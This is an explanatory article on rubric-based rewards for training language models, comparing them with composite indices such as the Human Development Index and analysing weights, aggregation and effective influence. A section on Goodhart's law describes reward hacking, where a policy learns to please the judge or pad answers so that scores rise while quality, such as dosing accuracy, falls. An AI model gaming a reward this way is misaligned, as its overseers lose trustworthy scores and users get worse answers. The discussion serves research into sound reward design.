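# Weights, aggregation and gaming in rubric-based rewards for language models

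## What is a rubric reward, and how does it resemble a composite index?

A large language model first learns to predict text and then learns from examples of good answers. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Scoring is easy where an answer key exists, because a program can compare the final number in a maths problem or run tests on code. A rubric reward is one way to score answers that have no key, such as medical advice and research reports. Someone writes a list of criteria for a good answer (the rubric), a second language model (the judge) decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula turns those decisions into one number.

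Statisticians have worked on much the same formula for decades. The Human Development Index combines figures on health, schooling and income into one score per country, and university rankings do something similar. Anyone who builds such a score or a rubric reward has to choose what to measure, how much weight to give each part and how to combine the parts.

### One medical prompt, from criteria to reward

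Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print an example from their training data. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning too much acid in the blood, and the prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer works out the full deficit as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose). It then recommends only about 150 mEq to begin with, because correcting too fast is risky. From that answer a language model wrote seven criteria, shortened here:

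| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the adjusted dose | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 |
| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | 2 |
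| Does not mention the risks of overcorrection | −1 |

The judge returns a verdict of yes or no on each line. Papers differ on how to add the verdicts up when some weights are negative. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the following rule, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

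An answer gets points equal to a positive weight if it meets the criterion, and points equal to the absolute value of a negative weight if it avoids the fault. Dividing by the total points available (23 here) keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so the maximum reward is the same for a prompt with twenty criteria as for one with seven.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, instead adds up the signed weights of the criteria an answer meets and divides by the sum of all the positive weights (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026). *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains that the denominator excludes penalties because an answer can at best avoid them, which adds nothing to the numerator, so the highest possible total is the sum of the positive weights. Scores can therefore be no higher than 1 but can fall below 0.

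It is easy to give a rubric item's weight the wrong sign. In their weighted-sum training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers above with 1.0 for items labelled "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall". Pitfalls got a positive value because the rubric is supposed to phrase them as things done right, such as "The response avoids misinformation". But the last line of the bicarbonate rubric describes the fault itself, so a literal reading rewards an answer for leaving the warning out. The item's title is "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", so a judge may well guess what the writer meant, but the total score would not reveal a wrong guess.

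### From reward to learning

The reward does not yet tell the training algorithm what to do. Most of the work discussed here uses group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). According to *OR Else* (2026), the method first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which later used it at larger scale for its reasoning model R1. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer then gets an advantage:

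$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward; GRPO uses the group's average instead. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) samples 8 and adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

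Take an invented group of four answers to the bicarbonate prompt, scored with the Mahmoud rule:

| Answer | Points of 23 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: formula, steps, 150 mEq, reason and warning; skips the blood values and the base deficit | 18 | 0.78 | +1.37 |
| B: formula, blood values, base deficit and a warning, but recommends all 780 mEq | 11 | 0.48 | +0.13 |
| C: 150 mEq with the reason and a warning, no working | 10 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
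| D: says the acidosis is severe, gives no dose and no warning | 2 | 0.09 | −1.45 |

Training nudges the policy towards answer B, which recommends more than five times the right first dose, and away from answer C, which has the right dose. This can happen because the reward is a sum, so points on lesser criteria can make up for missing an essential one. Index builders call this property compensation.

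The choice between the two scoring rules doesn't matter for this step. For any one prompt, each score is a straight-line function of the other. With these weights, $R = (22H + 1)/23$, where $H$ is the HealthBench-style score. Subtracting the group mean removes the added constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling factor, so the advantages are the same apart from the tiny effect of the 0.0001. The rules do give different results when someone averages scores over many prompts to report a benchmark result.

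If every answer in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For this reason, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists variation in the reward whenever answers differ in quality as the first property GRPO needs. Likewise, a criterion that all the answers meet adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out, whatever its weight. This is one reason a criterion's weight can be a poor guide to its influence.

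### Where the practice came from

Rubrics come from education, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of their use with language models. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI trained a model on feedback from written principles, but it used the same set for every prompt. HealthBench, a 2025 test for finished models, had separate criteria for each prompt. According to the survey, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 medical conversations.

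Two papers from July 2025 brought per-prompt lists into training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes checklists for 130,000 user instructions, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 on each item. A judge scored two answers on each item, the weighted averages determined which answer was better, and the model trained on the resulting pairs rather than on the scores themselves. Gunjal and colleagues used the score directly in GRPO. Their best-known result is a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training in which the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They got that result with a variant in which the judge reads the criteria and their labels and then gives one overall rating, with no explicit sum. Training on the weighted sum also beat the untrained model, but came second to that variant.

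By 2026, rubric rewards were an established part of language model training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists them as a third kind of reinforcement learning for language models, beside human feedback and checkable answers. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers' report on the model of that name, describes a rubric-based judge that scores research reports during training. All five models are Chinese. Shan and Shao warn that such reports often document the practice only in part, and the share of reward that comes from rubrics is not public for any leading model.

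### How to build a composite index

A composite index (or composite indicator) is a single score that combines several indicators according to some model of the thing measured. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote the standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). Its running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which scores countries on eight indicators, including patents per head, internet use and years of schooling. The handbook sets out ten steps for building an index, and nearly all have a counterpart in rubric training.

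| Step | In a country index | In a rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Define "technology achievement" and its parts | Decide what a good answer to the prompt has to do |
| 2. Selection | Choose the indicators | Write the criteria |
| 3. Missing data | Estimate absent figures | Decide how to count an unreadable verdict |
| 4. Structure of the data | Find indicators that move together | Find criteria that overlap |
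| 5. Scaling | Put patents and schooling on one scale | Turn verdicts into 0 or 1 |
| 6. Weighting and aggregation | Attach weights and combine | Attach weights and combine |
| 7. Robustness | Vary the choices and see which ranks move | Vary the choices and see which answers change places |
| 8. Back to the data | See what drives a country's score | Read the verdicts one criterion at a time |
| 9. Links to other measures | Compare with, say, GDP per head | Compare with a stronger judge, unused criteria or human ratings |
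| 10. Presentation | Charts and tables | Scores by criterion as well as in total |

Step 4 is easy to skip, but the bicarbonate rubric would have benefited from it. The rubric's first and fourth criteria reward the same arithmetic and together are worth 8 of the 23 points, while the right dose is worth 5.

Scaling seems simple in a rubric because yes and no are already 1 and 0, but a half-met criterion must then be scored as one or the other. The Step 3.5 Flash judge has a middle verdict, "partially satisfied", for such cases. *MatrixReward* (2026) comes closest to a composite index. It treats the group of answers as a table, with a row per answer and a column per criterion, rescales each column by its overall size and applies the weights. It then finds the best and worst value in each column and scores an answer as $D^-/(D^+ + D^-)$, where $D^+$ is its distance from the row of best values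 and $D^-$ its distance from the row of worst ones. This is a textbook method for ranking options on several criteria, used in training largely unchanged.

Statisticians still argue over whether to take step 6 at all. The handbook quotes a description of two camps, the "aggregators" and the "non-aggregators". The non-aggregators would publish only the separate indicators, because they regard the weights as arbitrary. GRPO requires one number per answer, so anyone who trains on a rubric with it has to aggregate, even if they leave that to the judge.

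### Where the comparison breaks down

The things an index ranks, such as countries' patents and schooling, usually stay the same while the statistician tries out different weights. Governments and universities do respond to rankings, but slowly and with some effort, whereas a policy responds at every update. In the main experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy went through about 12,500 medical prompts five times, moving each time towards whatever the formula rewarded. A flaw that would misplace a few countries in an index can therefore have a growing effect in training, as the policy produces more and more of the answers that benefit from it. A robustness test on a fixed set of answers is useful, but it cannot show what the policy will write a thousand updates later.

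Rubrics also change from prompt to prompt. The Technology Achievement Index applies the same eight indicators to every country, while the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues has 20,166 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each. A weight of 5 in one list therefore has no fixed relation to a weight of 5 in another. It is also harder to detect overlap between criteria. The handbook warns against using statistical tools for this when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators, and a single prompt offers perhaps 16 answers on seven criteria, all from the same model. A fixed list would give every prompt the same criteria, but Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they tried generic criteria. They attributed this to the requirements and common mistakes that a generic list misses.

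Readers of an index also want to know whether a country's score is high or low and whether it has improved since last year. Group-relative training discards both facts. A group that averages 0.9 and a group that averages 0.2 can produce identical advantages, so the better of two poor answers can be reinforced as strongly as the better of two excellent ones.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

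Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and a rubric reward is a target from the first training update.

In machine learning, this takes the form of reward hacking, or gaming, in which the training score goes up while the quality it stands for stays flat or gets worse. Neither term implies intent, since the algorithm only makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues use the term in this broad sense. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as the policy learning to cater to the training judge's preferences, shown by a widening gap between that judge's scores and a stronger judge's. The narrow definition is easier to measure,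 but it leaves out cases where the judge gets every verdict right and the rubric itself is at fault. Answer B above is one of these, because each of its 11 points is correct by the rubric. A single answer like this is only badly ranked. Reward hacking occurs if training fills the policy's output with tidy formulas, quoted blood values and stock warnings, and the average reward climbs while the doses get worse.

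## Does a criterion's weight tell you how much it counts?

The bicarbonate rubric gives 5 points for the right first dose and 2 for reading the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis. An answer that misses the dose therefore needs 5 points from other criteria to reach the same total, but this doesn't mean the dose has two and a half times as much effect on the final scores. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) makes this point about composite indices. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in the other. How far an indicator moves the final scores also depends on how much its values vary and how strongly it correlates with the other indicators.

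The people who set weights usually intend them to reflect importance, though. In one common method, called budget allocation, experts divide 100 tokens among the indicators, giving more to those they think matter more. The formula then uses these numbers as trade-off rates, which determine how large a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another.

### The dean's problem

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally when she evaluates her staff, so she gives each of the three scores a weight of one third and adds them up. To see how much each score counts, she computes its squared correlation with the total. This is 0 if the two have no linear relationship and 1 if the relationship is perfectly linear.

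Suppose the three scores each have a weight of 1/3 and are uncorrelated, but publications vary more from person to person, with a variance of 7 against 1 for each of the others. The total then has a variance of (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. The covariance of publications with the total is 7/3, so their squared correlation is (7/3)²/7 = 7/9. For teaching, it is (1/3)² = 1/9. (The paper prints 1/63, but its own definition gives 1/9.) Publications therefore count seven times as much as teaching, although their weights are equal.

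The dean can fix this by rescaling all three scores to the same variance. But if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, equal weights fail again:

| Situation | Publications | Teaching | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances 7, 1, 1; no correlation | 0.778 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Equal variances; teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 | 0.227 | 0.657 | 0.657 |

People who do well at teaching now also tend to do well at administration, so the total rises and falls with both. Publications aren't correlated with either, so they count about a third as much as each of them.

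The squared correlation misses curved relationships, so Paruolo and colleagues use a more general measure, the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson described in 1905:

$$S_i = \frac{V(E[y \mid x_i])}{V(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the total, $E[y \mid x_i]$ is the average total among cases with a given value of indicator $x_i$, and $V$ is the variance. $S_i$ is the fraction of the variance in the total that holding $x_i$ fixed would remove, on average. When the average total is a straight-line function of $x_i$, $S_i$ equals the squared correlation between $x_i$ and $y$. This is always true for a yes-or-no verdict, because there are only two averages and a straight line fits any two points.

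The S values of correlated indicators can add up to more than 1, as they do in the second row of the table. The psychology of testing has another measure, the effective weight, whose values always add up to 1:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i x_i,\, y)}{V(y)}$$

Effective weights can be negative, and the sign is useful for a rubric reward. Paruolo and colleagues consider negative values a drawback, because a share of the variance can't be negative.

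### Six published indices

Paruolo and colleagues then computed S for six real indices. In each index, they compared every other indicator's weight and S with those of the highest-weighted indicator. In the 2009 Human Development Index (HDI), for example, school enrolment had a third of the weight of GDP per head, but its S was 0.81 and that of GDP per head was 0.84, a ratio of 0.96. The weight ratio of 0.33 and the S ratio of 0.96 differ by 0.63, the largest gap in that index.

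| Index | Where weight and influence differ most | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| HDI, 2010 | Three equal weights; S runs from 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Equal weights, but S is 0.76 for rule of law and 0.50 for human development | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking | Output per academic has half the weight of articles in *Nature* and *Science*, but S is 0.76 against 0.88 | 0.36 |
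| Times Higher Education ranking | Employers' opinion has a quarter of the weight of academics' opinion, but S is 0.54 against 0.81 | 0.42 |
| HDI, 2009 | Enrolment has a third of the weight of GDP per head, but S is 0.81 against 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | "Sustainable World" and "Sustainable Use of Resources" have equal weights, but S is 0.06 against 0.64 | 0.91 |

The four indicators in the 2009 HDI had weights from 11% to 33% but were about equally influential. They correlate at 0.70 to 0.81, so each ranks the countries in much the same order, and the paper calls the weights "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index had the opposite problem because some of its parts correlate negatively, so a country's gains on one tend to come with losses on another.

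The gap statistic compares ratios of weights with ratios of S, and S grows with the square of the weight. An index with unequal weights would therefore show a gap even if its indicators were unrelated and had equal variances. This can't explain the gaps in the governance or sustainability rows, where the relevant weights are equal.

### When no sensible weights will do

Paruolo and colleagues use the term "inverse problem" for finding the weights that would give each part of an index its intended influence. If the relationships are linear, the problem has exactly one solution, but the weights in it aren't guaranteed to be positive. They tried it on five of the six indices, leaving out the 2010 HDI, which multiplies its parts and was already well balanced. Four needed at least one negative weight. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a usable solution, which raised the weight of "Sustainable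 World" from 0.29 to 0.41 and cut that of "Sustainable Use of Resources" from 0.29 to 0.16.

A two-indicator index shows why this happens. If the indicators correlate at 0.9 and the first has all the weight, the index is identical to the first indicator. The second indicator has a weight of zero, but its S is still 0.9² = 0.81. Only a negative weight on the second indicator can lower its S further.

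*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) examines the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. The index's developers wanted reporting practices to count twice as much as each of the other three parts. The weights that achieve this are 1.30 for reporting, 0.12 and 0.05 for two other parts, and −0.46 for safeguards and quality controls, so a country would lose points for better safeguards. Restricting the search to positive weights put nearly all the weight on reporting, still missed the target, and moved South Africa down 31 places. Becker and colleagues advise against applying such weights blindly and use them to learn which parts of an index are redundant.

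*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a one-line formula for the exact solution. The formula standardises the indicators and multiplies the stated weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix, which makes each indicator's correlation with the total proportional to its stated weight. For the dean, it gives 46% to publications and 27% to each of the other two, which makes all three equally influential. The coefficients can be negative. Beauducel and Kock suggest using the formula for investment funds, where a negative holding is meaningful, but in a rubric a negative coefficient would take points away for doing what the criterion asks. The formula also fails if an indicator doesn't vary, which is rare among countries but very common among sampled answers.

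### Eight answers to one prompt

A hypothetical rubric for a question about sudden chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for telling them to stop exercising and 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted. The policy writes eight answers. None mentions an ambulance, four say to stop exercising and six ask about the duration. The answers that say to stop exercising ask about the duration as often as those that don't.

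| Number of answers | Stop exercising (3) | Duration (2) | Points of 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | 5 | +1.15 |
| 1 | yes | no | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | no | yes | 2 | −0.58 |
| 1 | no | no | 0 | −1.73 |

If a fraction $p$ of the answers meets a criterion, the verdict has a variance of $p(1-p)$. When criteria don't correlate, each one adds $w^2 p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total:

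| Criterion | Nominal share | Contribution to variance | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 50% | 25 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 0% |
| Stop exercising | 30% | 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 | 75% |
| Ask about duration | 20% | 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 25% |

The criterion with half the points has no influence whatsoever, because identical verdicts cancel out.

Even in the ideal case, where the eight answers covered every combination of verdicts once, each criterion would have the same variance and the shares would be proportional to the squared weights. Squaring exaggerates the differences between the weights, so the shares would be 66%, 24% and 11% rather than 50%, 30% and 20%.

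*CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, separates the reward by criterion in a way that connects price and influence. With $g_{ik}$ for the verdict on answer $i$, $p_k$ for the fraction of answers that meet criterion $k$, and $W$ for the sum of the weights:

$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_k w_k\,(g_{ik} - p_k)$$

If two answers differ only on criterion $k$, their scores always differ by $w_k/W$, the share of the weight the rubric gives that criterion, regardless of the other answers in the group. But a criterion can influence training only when some answers in the group meet it and others don't.

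Groups like this are common in practice. *RuACT* (2026) counted verdicts while training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues. It covered 122,768 cases, each being one criterion for one prompt, judged on all the sampled answers. No answer met the criterion in 25.19% of cases, and every answer met it in 35.69%, so the criterion had no influence on the update in 60.88% of cases.

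### Criteria that pull against each other

The chest-pain example left out correlation. The four bicarbonate answers from the previous section have plenty of it, and their effective weights look like this:

| Criterion | Answers that meet it | Nominal share | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | A, B | 22% | 33% |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | A, C | 22% | 29% |
| Explains the partial correction | A, C | 17% | 23% |
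| Shows steps, then the adjusted dose | A | 13% | 18% |
| Uses weight and blood values | B | 13% | 2% |
| Recognises severe acidosis | B, D | 9% | −12% |
| Mentions the risks of overcorrection | A, B, C | 4% | 6% |

Recognising severe acidosis earns 2 points, but its effective weight is negative. Of the two answers that recognise it, B scores about average and D scores far below average. Their mean advantage is −0.66, while the two answers that leave it out average +0.66. This update therefore makes the policy less likely to recognise severe acidosis.

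The correlation ratio would not show this. Squaring removes the sign, so the acidosis criterion gets an S of 0.44, the same as the criterion for the right dose. Finding out what a rubric reward teaches a model therefore requires the effective weights, or at least the sign of the correlation.

With four answers, a result like this can happen by chance, and the next group may reverse it. But if two criteria conflict in most groups, for example because one asks for brevity and the other for a full explanation, scores on the criterion with less influence can fall throughout training.

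Positive correlation seems to be more common, at least in rubrics for long reports. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) uses a rubric with five criteria meant to measure separate qualities. Across 210 attempts by AI agents, the correlations between scores on these criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60, and the paper concludes that the rubric probably measures two or three things. The attempts come from several agents, so some of the correlation may be due to stronger agents doing better on every criterion. Scores for one policy's answers to a single prompt could correlate less.

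### The judge's hidden weights

So far the judge has made no mistakes. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* examines what happens to the weights when it does, or when the reward uses a continuous score in place of a yes or no. In its experiments the score $D_k$ is the log-probability that the judge gives to "Yes" minus the one it gives to "No". Let $Y_k$ be 1 if the answer truly meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward gain is the difference between the judge's average scores in the two cases:

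$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid Y_k = 1] - E[D_k \mid Y_k = 0]$$

Truly meeting the criterion then raises the expected reward in proportion to $w_k\Delta_k$, so the effect depends on the judge's gain $\Delta_k$ as well as the nominal weight $w_k$. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the judge's rate of correct yeses minus its rate of false ones. A judge that says yes to 90% of the answers that meet a criterion and to 40% of those that don't has a gain of 0.5, so a weight of 4 works like a weight of 2 with a perfect judge. For Mistral-7B, a small model, the gains on yes-or-no verdicts averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so the judge reduced some weights much more than others.

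To see when this spoils a ranking, the paper divides the reward difference between two answers into three parts. With equal weights and $K$ criteria:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(n_i - n_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{noise}}$$

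Here $n_i$ is the number of criteria answer $i$ really meets, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ (unrelated to the effective weight) is how far a score lies from the judge's average for that case. Suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 10 and 25. Answer $i$ meets the first two and answer $j$ only the third. The base signal favours $i$ by 5 but the imbalance favours $j$ by 6.67, so $j$, the worse answer, wins even without noise.

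The obvious remedy made rankings less accurate in a test on the PointRubric dataset. It rescales each criterion's scores so that answers that fail the criterion average 0 and answers that meet it average 1. The share of groups that Mistral-7B's scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.89% to 79.14%. The test favored rescaling in two ways. PointRubric supplies the true labels that rescaling needs, which a real training run doesn't have, and the correct ranking depended only on the number of criteria each answer met.

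This happens because rescaling also divides the noise by the gain. Three points of noise become 0.15 on a criterion with a gain of 20, but 1.5 on a criterion with a gain of 2, which is more than the whole distance between failing and passing. A small gain often means that the judge can barely tell whether an answer meets the criterion. Such a criterion has little effect on the raw sum, but equalising the gains amplifies both its effect and its noise.

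The paper's own method, Dual-Center Clipping, leaves the gains unequal but limits how much any one score can affect the reward. It pools all the scores in a group of answers, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. It then raises any score below the low median to that median, lowers any score above the high median to that median, and leaves the rest unchanged. Each answer's reward is the ordinary weighted average of its clipped scores, so a criterion can separate the rewards of two answers by at most its share of the total weight times the distance between the medians.

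Clipping raised Mistral-7B's figure on PointRubric from 75.30% to 77.22%, or eight more groups out of 417. Qwen3.6-27B gained only two groups there, but on a second dataset its figure rose from 36.99% to 42.12%. The training results are more impressive. Mistral-7B scored 43.32 on WritingBench before training, 45.83 after training on raw scores and 52.24 after training on clipped ones, averaged over three runs. But no run used plain yes-or-no verdicts, the usual choice in rubric training, so the comparison doesn't show that clipping beats them.

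Another experiment in the paper used PointRubric, which has official weights of 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones, and defined the correct ranking by the total under those weights. Across five ways of combining the scores and two judges, using the official weights instead of equal ones improved the results in four cases, worsened them in four and made no difference in two. The improvements included both trials with yes-or-no verdicts. With continuous scores, knowing the right weights did not reliably help, because the judge's gains had already changed them.

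### Is matching influence to weight the right aim?

There is a good argument that a published index is misleading when a criterion's weight differs from its actual influence, because readers will believe a publisher who says that reporting counts for 40%. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that developers either report each criterion's actual influence next to its weight or choose weights that bring the two closer.

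In training, the argument is weaker, because a criterion's weight and its influence can't both stay constant as more answers meet it. Suppose half the answers advise calling an ambulance at first, and later seven in eight do. To contribute as much variance as before, that criterion would need a weight of about 7.6 instead of 5. The penalty for omitting the advice would then depend on how many other answers in the group included it. A fixed weight seems easier to defend, because the rubric's author can at least ask whether 5 points elsewhere should make up for the omission.

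A criterion has no influence when every answer meets it or when none does, but only the second case is clearly a defect. If every answer meets it, the policy has nothing left to learn on that point, provided the verdicts are right, and the full penalty returns as soon as one answer fails. If no answer meets it, the policy is failing at something the rubric requires and gets no signal about it. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, therefore keep the human weights for evaluation and adapt only the training weights.

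Correcting for correlation has better support, though its aim is accuracy rather than fidelity to anyone's stated weights. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, multiply equal weights by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, a gentler correction than the one Beauducel and Kock use. For the dean it would give roughly 39%, 30% and 30%. With these weights, GPT-4o as the judge picked the better of two answers in 73.3% of JudgeBench cases, compared with 70.0% for equal weights and 72.4% for weights assigned by a language model. The 0.9-point gap between the first and last figures is about three pairs out of 350. On a much larger set of human preferences, the figures were 73.7%, 71.2% and 72.6%, so the advantage is small but probably real.

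Two criteria can be correlated because they reward the same thing or because good answers tend to meet both, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. In the bicarbonate rubric, the formula and the worked steps overlap in content, so cutting their combined weight makes sense. The right dose and the reason for it are also correlated in that group, but a doctor would want both. *MatrixReward* also takes correlation into account, but it gives more weight to criteria on which the answers vary more, so it widens some of the differences that the dean was trying to remove. The paper acknowledges that these weights do not measure a criterion's importance to the prompt.

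Making each criterion's influence match its stated weight also helps less if the weights themselves are poor. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation across 48 rubrics was only 0.195, and it was negative in 10 of them, where the experts tended to give more points to criteria the panel rated less necessary.

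## Who sets the weights, and can they be justified?

The experts' points and the panel's ratings hardly agreed, but this is a defect only if both were supposed to measure the same thing. Some weights express a value judgment, as when a hospital decides that a missed warning is five times as bad as a missed courtesy. Others are predictive, chosen so that the highest-scoring answer is the one a human reader would pick. To justify a value weight, its author has to show who made the decision, why they had the right to make it, and that they accept the trade-offs it implies. To justify a predictive weight, its author has to show that the resulting scores agree with human verdicts that weren't used to choose it.

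Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005), in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, a forerunner of the OECD handbook, call weights value judgements whatever method produces them. They weighted the Technology Achievement Index in five ways and ranked 23 countries each time:

| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Budget allocation | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
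| United States | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| South Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |

South Korea ranks second under pairwise comparison because the experts' answers put 46% of the weight on high-tech exports and university enrolment, compared with 25% under equal weights. Each method has, or could have, a counterpart in rubric training.

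### Asking experts or a language model

In budget allocation, experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, which assumes that they can compare all of them at once. In 1991, 400 German experts gave very consistent weights to air pollution indicators, although some came from industry and others from the environmental sector. But Nardo and colleagues expect inconsistent answers with more than about 10 indicators, and they warn that experts may give points for urgency instead of importance, for example by giving ozone more points because governments have neglected it.

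The closest rubric counterpart is HealthBench, where physicians assigned points to the criteria they wrote. They had no fixed total to divide, so giving one criterion more points did not require giving another fewer. A physician could also run into the urgency problem by giving a criterion extra points because models often forget it. This might help training, but it would overstate how much the omission matters to a patient.

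The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, breaks the choice of weights into many small judgements. Experts compare two indicators at a time and say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. The weights are the principal eigenvector of the resulting table of ratios. They fit the ratios exactly if the ratios are consistent with each other, and are a compromise if they aren't.

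*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to rubrics, with a language model in place of the experts. The model compares each pair of criteria in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. Every accepted preference enters the table as the same fixed ratio. With a ratio of 3, suppose the model ranks the right dose above the reason for it, and ranks both above the worked steps. Consistency would require the dose to matter nine times as much as the steps, but the table has 3. The eigenvector gives the three criteria 58%, 28% and 14%, so the dose ends up with about 4.3 times the weight of the steps. If the preferences are circular, all three criteria get equal weights. When a table is too inconsistent, the model compares every pair again, given its earlier answers and the reasons for them.

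Yang and colleagues compared this with other weighting methods on six sets of answer pairs, where the task is to pick the better answer. All the methods used the same criteria and verdicts. Averaged over the six sets, the accuracies were:

| Source of the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| Numbers written directly by a language model | 73.2% |
| Importance labels, as in Rubrics as Rewards | 74.5% |
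| Correlations between verdicts, as in Shen and colleagues | 74.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons by a language model | 75.7% |

Weights that a model writes in one go were barely better than equal weights, and on two of the six sets they were worse. The new method's ratio and consistency threshold were tuned separately for each set, which may account for some of its lead. The exact ratio hardly mattered, though, since every tested value of 2 or more beat the best rival on average across four sets. Ranking the criteria correctly by importance seems to matter more than the numbers assigned to them. The method's main drawback is the number of queries it needs, with one round taking 42 for seven criteria and 380 for twenty.

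Labels take less work and give a rough order of importance. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label each criterion, then chose the number for each label by hand. This assumes that the gap between "Essential" and "Optional" is the same on every prompt. It also creates trade-offs that may be unintended. With weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional criteria, meeting one important and one optional criterion adds as much to the score as meeting an essential one, and meeting four optional criteria adds more. Gunjal and colleagues themselves say that fixed weighted sums can be brittle and hard to tune.

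Yang and colleagues concede that a language model may lack the knowledge to rank criteria in fields such as healthcare. A model also lacks the authority that a hospital has to decide how to weigh caution against brevity for its own patients. Weights written by a model therefore need to be either tested against human verdicts or approved by someone with that authority.

### Taking the weights from data

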